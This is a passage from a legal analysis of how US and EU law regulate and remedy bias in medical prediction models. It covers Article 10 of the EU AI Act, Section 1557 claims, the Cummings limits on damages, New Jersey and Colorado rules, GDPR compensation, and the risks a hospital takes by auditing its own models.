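Point (d) is valuable because it covers the choice of label. A developer that uses cost to represent need would have to write that assumption down, and a regulator could then question it. Point (f) applies especially to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as in the example of the nurses and the patient records. Article 10(3) also requires the data to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

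Article 10 does not specify a measure of bias or the largest acceptable gap. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management, and the standards bodies are still working on the rest.

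These duties do not bind anyone yet. The European Union regulation of July 2026 set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, and at 2 August 2028 for products that fall under other EU safety laws. The later date applies to most medical devices that contain AI, according to *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* by the law firm Arthur Cox. A triage tool can fall into both categories. The regulation settles which approval procedure such a tool must follow but leaves some doubt about the date, so a cautious provider would prepare for the earlier one.

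If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. For example, if a company launches a sepsis alert in 2027 and does not significantly change its design, a private clinic could buy a new copy in 2032 that never had to meet Article 10. For a public hospital, which probably counts as a public authority, the company would have to comply by August 2030.

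This arrangement gives the company an incentive to leave bias uncorrected. If it discovers in 2029 that its alert misses too many patients in one group, retraining the alert with a different label would probably count as a significant change and trigger the full set of duties, which the company would avoid by leaving the alert unchanged. The company can avoid this problem by auditing and correcting its model before August 2028. The GDPR and the equality laws still apply to hospitals that use the alert, whatever its age.

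Article 10's requirements for medical devices could also be reduced. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where providers of regulated products can be excused from parts of the Act, including Article 10, because another law already gives equivalent protection. These exemptions must not lower the overall level of protection. EU device law requires clinical evidence that a device works for its intended patients, but it has nothing as specific about bias as Article 10(2), so a full exemption from Article 10 would be hard to justify.

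The other change, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, goes further. It would move medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). Most of the Act, including Article 10, does not apply directly to high-risk products in Section B. Device law would become the main framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), and any duty to look for bias would have to come through it. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable for bias, because a device can perform well on average in clinical tests and still perform badly for one group. The European Parliament is due to vote on the revision in December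 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), and the member states would then have to agree to a final text.

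## Who can enforce these rules, and what a breach costs

Suppose a woman has diabetes and heart failure, and her hospital uses the hypothetical care-management score trained on cost. She often couldn't get to appointments, so her past bills are low and her score falls below the threshold. A few months later she spends a week in hospital with a complication that a nurse would probably have caught. She could be a Black patient in Ohio, or a patient in Lyon from an ethnic minority whose members the score misses more often than other equally ill patients. Her legal options differ greatly between the two places.

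### A complaint to OCR

In Ohio, her cheapest option is a complaint to OCR, which is free and doesn't require a lawyer. She normally has to file within 180 days of the discrimination. She may not learn about the score until much later, but OCR can extend the deadline for good cause. OCR can also review a hospital without a complaint.

If OCR finds a violation, it must first seek voluntary compliance, usually through an agreement that the hospital will change its practice and report back. If that fails, HHS can refer the case to the Justice Department or begin to withdraw federal funds. Withdrawal requires a hearing, a formal finding and a report to Congress 30 days in advance, and can apply only to the programme, or part of it, where the violation occurred. OCR cannot fine a hospital for discrimination, although it can fine one for breaching health privacy rules.

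Threatening to withhold federal funding has worked before. In 1966, when hospitals had to desegregate to join the new Medicare programme, more than a thousand did so within months. But HHS hardly ever cuts off funding, because few hospitals could survive without Medicare and Medicaid.

When HHS ended disparate-impact liability in July 2026, it said that OCR would keep investigating complaints and seeking voluntary resolutions, but OCR now has to find intent in complaints about race. The patient's better argument is that the hospital ignored its duties under section 92.210, which cover the score because age and sex are inputs. She can argue this without proving a motive. Even if OCR agreed, the hospital would probably promise to examine the tool, and she would receive no compensation.

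### A private suit under Section 1557

Since Sandoval, private claimants under Title VI have had to prove intentional discrimination. A patient who cannot prove it would therefore sue under Section 1557 instead, but judges have disagreed about whether that section allows patients to sue over unintended racial effects.

In Rumble v. Fairview Health Services (2015), a transgender man sued a Minnesota hospital over hostile treatment. The judge thought Congress had probably meant Section 1557 to have one standard for every ground, because it would be odd if a patient could challenge unintended effects on disabled people but not on Black people. The same year, a federal judge in Pennsylvania concluded in a case about the price of Gilead's hepatitis C drugs that each ground instead keeps the rules of the older statute it comes from. Under that reading, Sandoval bars a claim based on racial effects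 alone. HHS endorsed the broader, single-standard reading in 2016 and abandoned it in 2020.

The Pennsylvania reading has largely prevailed. The two appeals courts that disagreed about disability in the HIV drug cases both rejected a single standard. The patient in Ohio would therefore have to prove intent. A judge would let her demand the hospital's data only if she already had facts that made intent plausible, and most of those facts are in that data.

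### What Cummings left to claim

Even if she does find such facts, Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller (2022) limits what she can win. Jane Cummings, who was deaf and legally blind, asked a Texas physiotherapy practice for a sign language interpreter. The practice refused and suggested written notes, lip-reading or gestures. She sued under the Rehabilitation Act and the Affordable Care Act, and the harm she alleged was mainly humiliation and distress.

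The Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3. It treats federal funding as a kind of contract. The recipient accepts conditions in return for money, and is liable only for remedies it could have expected when it accepted. Damages for emotional distress are unusual in contract law, so the Court excluded them. It had excluded punitive damages in an earlier case. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that contract law does allow damages for emotional distress where a breach is particularly likely to cause it, and that discrimination is an obvious example.

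The majority's contract analogy fits patients badly, since many of the harms of being refused care aren't financial losses. If the patient in Ohio paid $2,500 towards her hospital stay and lost $1,500 in wages, she could claim $4,000. Lower courts disagree about whether she could also claim for the lost opportunity to have a nurse. She could ask for an order to change the score if the hospital is likely to score her again. The court can make the hospital pay her lawyer if she wins, but a $4,000 claim that needs a statistician is hard for a lawyer to take on.

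### State laws that fill part of the gap

She would be in a much better position in New Jersey. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025, five days after the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules. The New Jersey rules implement the state's Law Against Discrimination, which lists hospitals among the public accommodations it covers.

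A claim under the rules follows much the same steps as the old federal test for disparate impact. The patient needs empirical evidence, but this may include national and state statistics, which helps if she can't see the hospital's own figures. She can complain to the state or sue, and the statute allows damages for distress.

The provisions on automated tools concern employers, as Insider NJ (2025) reports, but the general ban applies to any practice. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025), the state maintains that the rules "do not create additional liability". If that is right, such claims could continue under the statute even if a court struck down the rules.

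By contrast, Colorado's 2024 AI law, which would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the Justice Department asked to join the suit on 24 April 2026 (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Accounts of what happened next differ. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a court order of 27 April blocked enforcement, while Lowenstein Sandler says the state's attorney general decided not to enforce the law that summer.

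In May the state replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. The new law drops mandatory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, according to Mondaq. It instead requires notices, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision and, where commercially reasonable, human review. Hospitals and other health care bodies covered by HIPAA need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, with fuller disclosures when a tool decides who gets financial assistance. Most of the law also does not apply to medical devices that the FDA oversees.

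The exemptions do not cover the section on liability, however, which could matter to a hospital. In a suit under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, the court must divide fault between the tool's developer and its user. If it assigns 60% to the hospital and 40% to the vendor, each is liable for its share. A contract that shifts liability for one party's own discrimination to the other is void. Section 1557 gives an Ohio patient no such claim against the vendor. But the Colorado law creates no new right to sue, so a patient would still need an existing state law that covers unintended effects.

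Only the attorney general can enforce the law's notice and review duties, and until 2030 he must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that businesses have only the attorney general's statement that he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Insurers follow a separate Colorado statute on unfair discrimination by algorithms, and in 2025 the state extended its governance rules under that statute to health insurers.

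California's law on health insurers' algorithms, SB 1120, has applied since January 2025. An insurer's software must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances, may not discriminate directly or indirectly, and must be open to inspection by state regulators. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The law doesn't cover employers that pay their staff's claims themselves, and federal law displaces it for private Medicare plans. It also doesn't cover a hospital's care-management score. A patient could challenge such a score under a broader California statute on state-funded programmes. That statute's regulations cover discriminatory effects, and it allows private suits for a court order but not for damages.

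### Federal challenges to the state laws

The April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability also directed the Attorney General to look for grounds on which federal law might override state disparate-impact laws. The government made the main constitutional argument in the Colorado case, where, as quoted by Proskauer, it claimed that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes makes developers "expressly use demographic characteristics" when they build a model. On this argument, a state that imposes the duty compels discrimination and so violates the Equal Protection Clause. The Justice Department also objected that Colorado's 2024 law excused some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

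The Mortgage Bankers Association raised similar points when it sued New Jersey on 3 September 2026. It also argues that federal law overrides the rule, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026). No judge had ruled when the article appeared. The association wants the court to strike down the whole rule or, failing that, the parts on housing and home lending. Striking down only those parts would leave hospitals covered.

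For medical models, the equal protection argument has the same weakness as HHS's argument about racial balancing, since a hospital can retrain a score on illness without adding race to it. New Jersey is more vulnerable on a line in its rule, quoted in the lawsuit, that allows an interest in diversity to justify a challenged practice. The argument that federal law overrides the state rule looks weak in health care, because Section 1557 provides that it does not supersede "State laws that provide additional protections against discrimination".

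State AI laws are also being challenged. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the challenges from Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened some of their broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such power. Neither an executive order nor a policy statement can repeal a state law, so the outcome depends largely on Congress.

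A House draft in June proposed a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The later bill, H.R. 9925, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law and rules governing those who use AI, and one of its two sponsors now wants it to preserve stronger state laws too. A hospital's liability under New Jersey law would probably remain under such a bill, but a state could find it harder to make vendors submit to outside audits. xAI's challenge could still delay the start of Colorado's new law, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May.

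### A complaint to a data protection authority

The patient in Lyon can complain free of charge to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The CNIL must tell her within three months how the complaint is progressing, and she can go to court if it doesn't. It can demand documents, inspect the hospital, and order changes to the scoring or stop it.

The GDPR has two ceilings for fines. For breaches of organisational duties, such as failing to carry out an impact assessment, the maximum is €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the basic principles, of the conditions for using health data, or of patients' rights, it is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €40 million for unfair processing. Member states may exempt public bodies from fines. France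 exempts the state but not public hospitals.

Fines in health care are far below the ceilings. The bodies in Friuli Venezia Giulia paid €55,000 each, and in 2022 the CNIL fined the software company Dedalus Biologie €1.5 million after a leak of medical data on nearly 500,000 people. The fines go to the treasury, not the patients. The EU Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 that an authority need not impose a penalty for every breach. Once the AI Act's postponed duties start, breaches of the rules on high-risk systems will carry separate fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

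### Compensation and group claims

The patient in Lyon can herself sue for compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers financial loss and non-material damage, including the distress that Cummings excludes in Ohio. In the leading case, Austria's postal company had predicted people's political leanings, and one man was upset that it had linked him to a far-right party. In May 2023 the Court of Justice held that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness.

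Awards can be small. In November 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested about €100 for people who had merely lost control of their data in a Facebook leak. Compensation for a week in hospital would be much higher, but the patient must show that the breach caused the stay. If the hospital's only breach was failing to tell her about the score, she would probably have missed the nursing programme anyway. She therefore needs a court to accept that the biased score itself made the processing unfair or inaccurate, which is the least settled part of the law. The hospital must show that it complied, and the Court presumes the hospital was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

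Article 80 of the GDPR lets a patient authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for her, and to collect compensation if national law allows it. Member states may also let such organisations act without a patient's instructions, though not to claim compensation under that article. France went further in 2025 by allowing group actions over almost any legal breach by a business or public body. Group actions suit cases about biased scores because one statistical analysis can support every patient's claim.

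### Help from an equality body

The patient can bring a discrimination claim as well. Two EU directives of 2024 set minimum standards for equality bodies, which are public bodies that help victims of discrimination. Member states had until 19 June 2026 to comply. Equality bodies must be independent and adequately resourced. They must advise complainants and be able to investigate and at least submit observations in court. The preamble to one of the directives mentions the risks of automated systems in its discussion of resources.

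France's Defender of Rights can require a hospital to hand over information and can ask a judge to enforce the request. It may recommend a remedy or broker a settlement, but it can't order compensation. A patient who sues can recover compensation for distress, and the hospital can't end the case just by paying her. In Braathens (2021), an airline offered a passenger the money he claimed but denied discrimination, and the Court of Justice held that he was entitled to have a court decide whether discrimination had occurred.

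### Who must prove what, and with what evidence

| Route | The patient must show | The hospital must show | What she can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 suit over race | Intent | Little, unless her evidence points to intent | Financial losses, a court order |
| New Jersey law | Unequal effect, then a better alternative if the hospital justifies the score | Necessity | Losses, distress, a court order |
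| GDPR Article 82 | A breach, damage and a causal link | That it complied or was not at fault | Losses and distress |
| French discrimination law | Facts that suggest discrimination | No discrimination, or a justification | Losses and distress |

American courts give claimants the stronger tool for getting evidence. In discovery, the pre-trial stage when each side must hand over relevant material, a claimant can demand the model's scores, its documentation and the vendor's emails. But she reaches discovery only if her claim survives the motion to dismiss. In New Jersey, evidence of unequal effects could be enough for that. In Ohio, she might first look for clues in her own records, in published studies of the product or, if the hospital is public, through a state records request.

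The patient in Lyon has more ways to start. She can request her own data under Article 15, and because the hospital is public, she can also request administrative documents about the algorithm, including source code, subject to trade secrets. The CNIL and the Defender of Rights can obtain more than she can. The AI Act will also give equality bodies access to the documentation for high-risk systems once providers have to produce it. But the evidence she needs most is ethnic data, which none of these routes can provide because the hospital never collected it.

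### Can a hospital's own audit be used against it?

An audit that finds a disparity is useful to a claimant in both systems. Most US federal courts reject a general privilege for self-criticism. Communications with lawyers for legal advice stay confidential, but the underlying scores and outcomes don't, so a claimant's expert can repeat the analysis. The hospital also can't easily keep an audit secret while also relying on it to show OCR that it made reasonable efforts.

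The audit could support a legal claim by a Black patient if managers ignored the gap, or by a white patient if they changed the model to reach a racial target. The legal risk grew in May 2025, when the Justice Department announced that it would use the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages, against recipients of federal funding that knowingly break civil rights laws, including through diversity programmes. *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025) advises institutions to involve lawyers when they adopt or revise a policy, and to document reasons that do not rely on protected characteristics.

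US lending law handles this problem more sensibly. It gives a lender a limited privilege for certain tests of its own compliance if it corrects the likely violations it finds. Health care has no equivalent. For racial effects outside section 92.210, a hospital now has a perverse federal incentive not to test, because testing creates evidence that could be used against it and not testing carries little risk.

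EU law does not keep audits secret either, and an authority can demand the impact assessment. But not auditing is riskier for a European hospital, because once a patient establishes a presumption of discrimination, a hospital with no audit has nothing to justify its score. When setting a fine, an authority must also consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, what the controller did to reduce the harm and how far it cooperated. The fine should therefore be lower if the hospital corrected the problems an audit found, and higher if managers ignored them.

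### How many cases there are

As of early December 2026, no US agency appears to have published a penalty or settlement over unequal results from a medical prediction model. The nearest federal examples are OCR's pandemic investigations of rules for rationing care. After the 2019 care-management study, two New York state regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the model, and told it to show that the model was not discriminatory or stop using it. In 2022 California's attorney general asked 30 hospital chiefs about racial bias in their software. Neither inquiry appears to have led to a public penalty. The kidney lawsuits are more numerous, but they concern the use of race as an input.

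In Europe, the clearest cases are the Italian authority's three fines and eight reprimands over health prediction, but the authority did not find unequal results in any of them. European bodies have acted against discriminatory scoring outside medicine. Besides the Dutch fine over childcare benefits, a Finnish tribunal prohibited a credit company's scoring method in 2018 because it relied on sex, age, language and place of residence. Neither US nor European authorities, therefore, appear to have found unequal results from a medical model in an enforcement case.

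A lack of public cases is weak evidence that the models are fair. Suppose a score wrongly passes over 10,000 patients from one group. If one in 20 learns that a score played a part, one in 20 of those suspects a pattern, and one in ten of those complains, the authorities receive two or three complaints. These rates are invented, but patients do face an obstacle at each step. Agencies also close many cases without publishing them, and companies settle in private. Some problems may also have been fixed before they led to a case. The manufacturer of the care-management score, for example, worked on a new label without any regulator's order.

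Because there are no cases, hospitals cannot yet look up how large a gap an authority will tolerate. The lack of cases also makes a penalty seem unlikely to a hospital deciding whether to pay for an audit.
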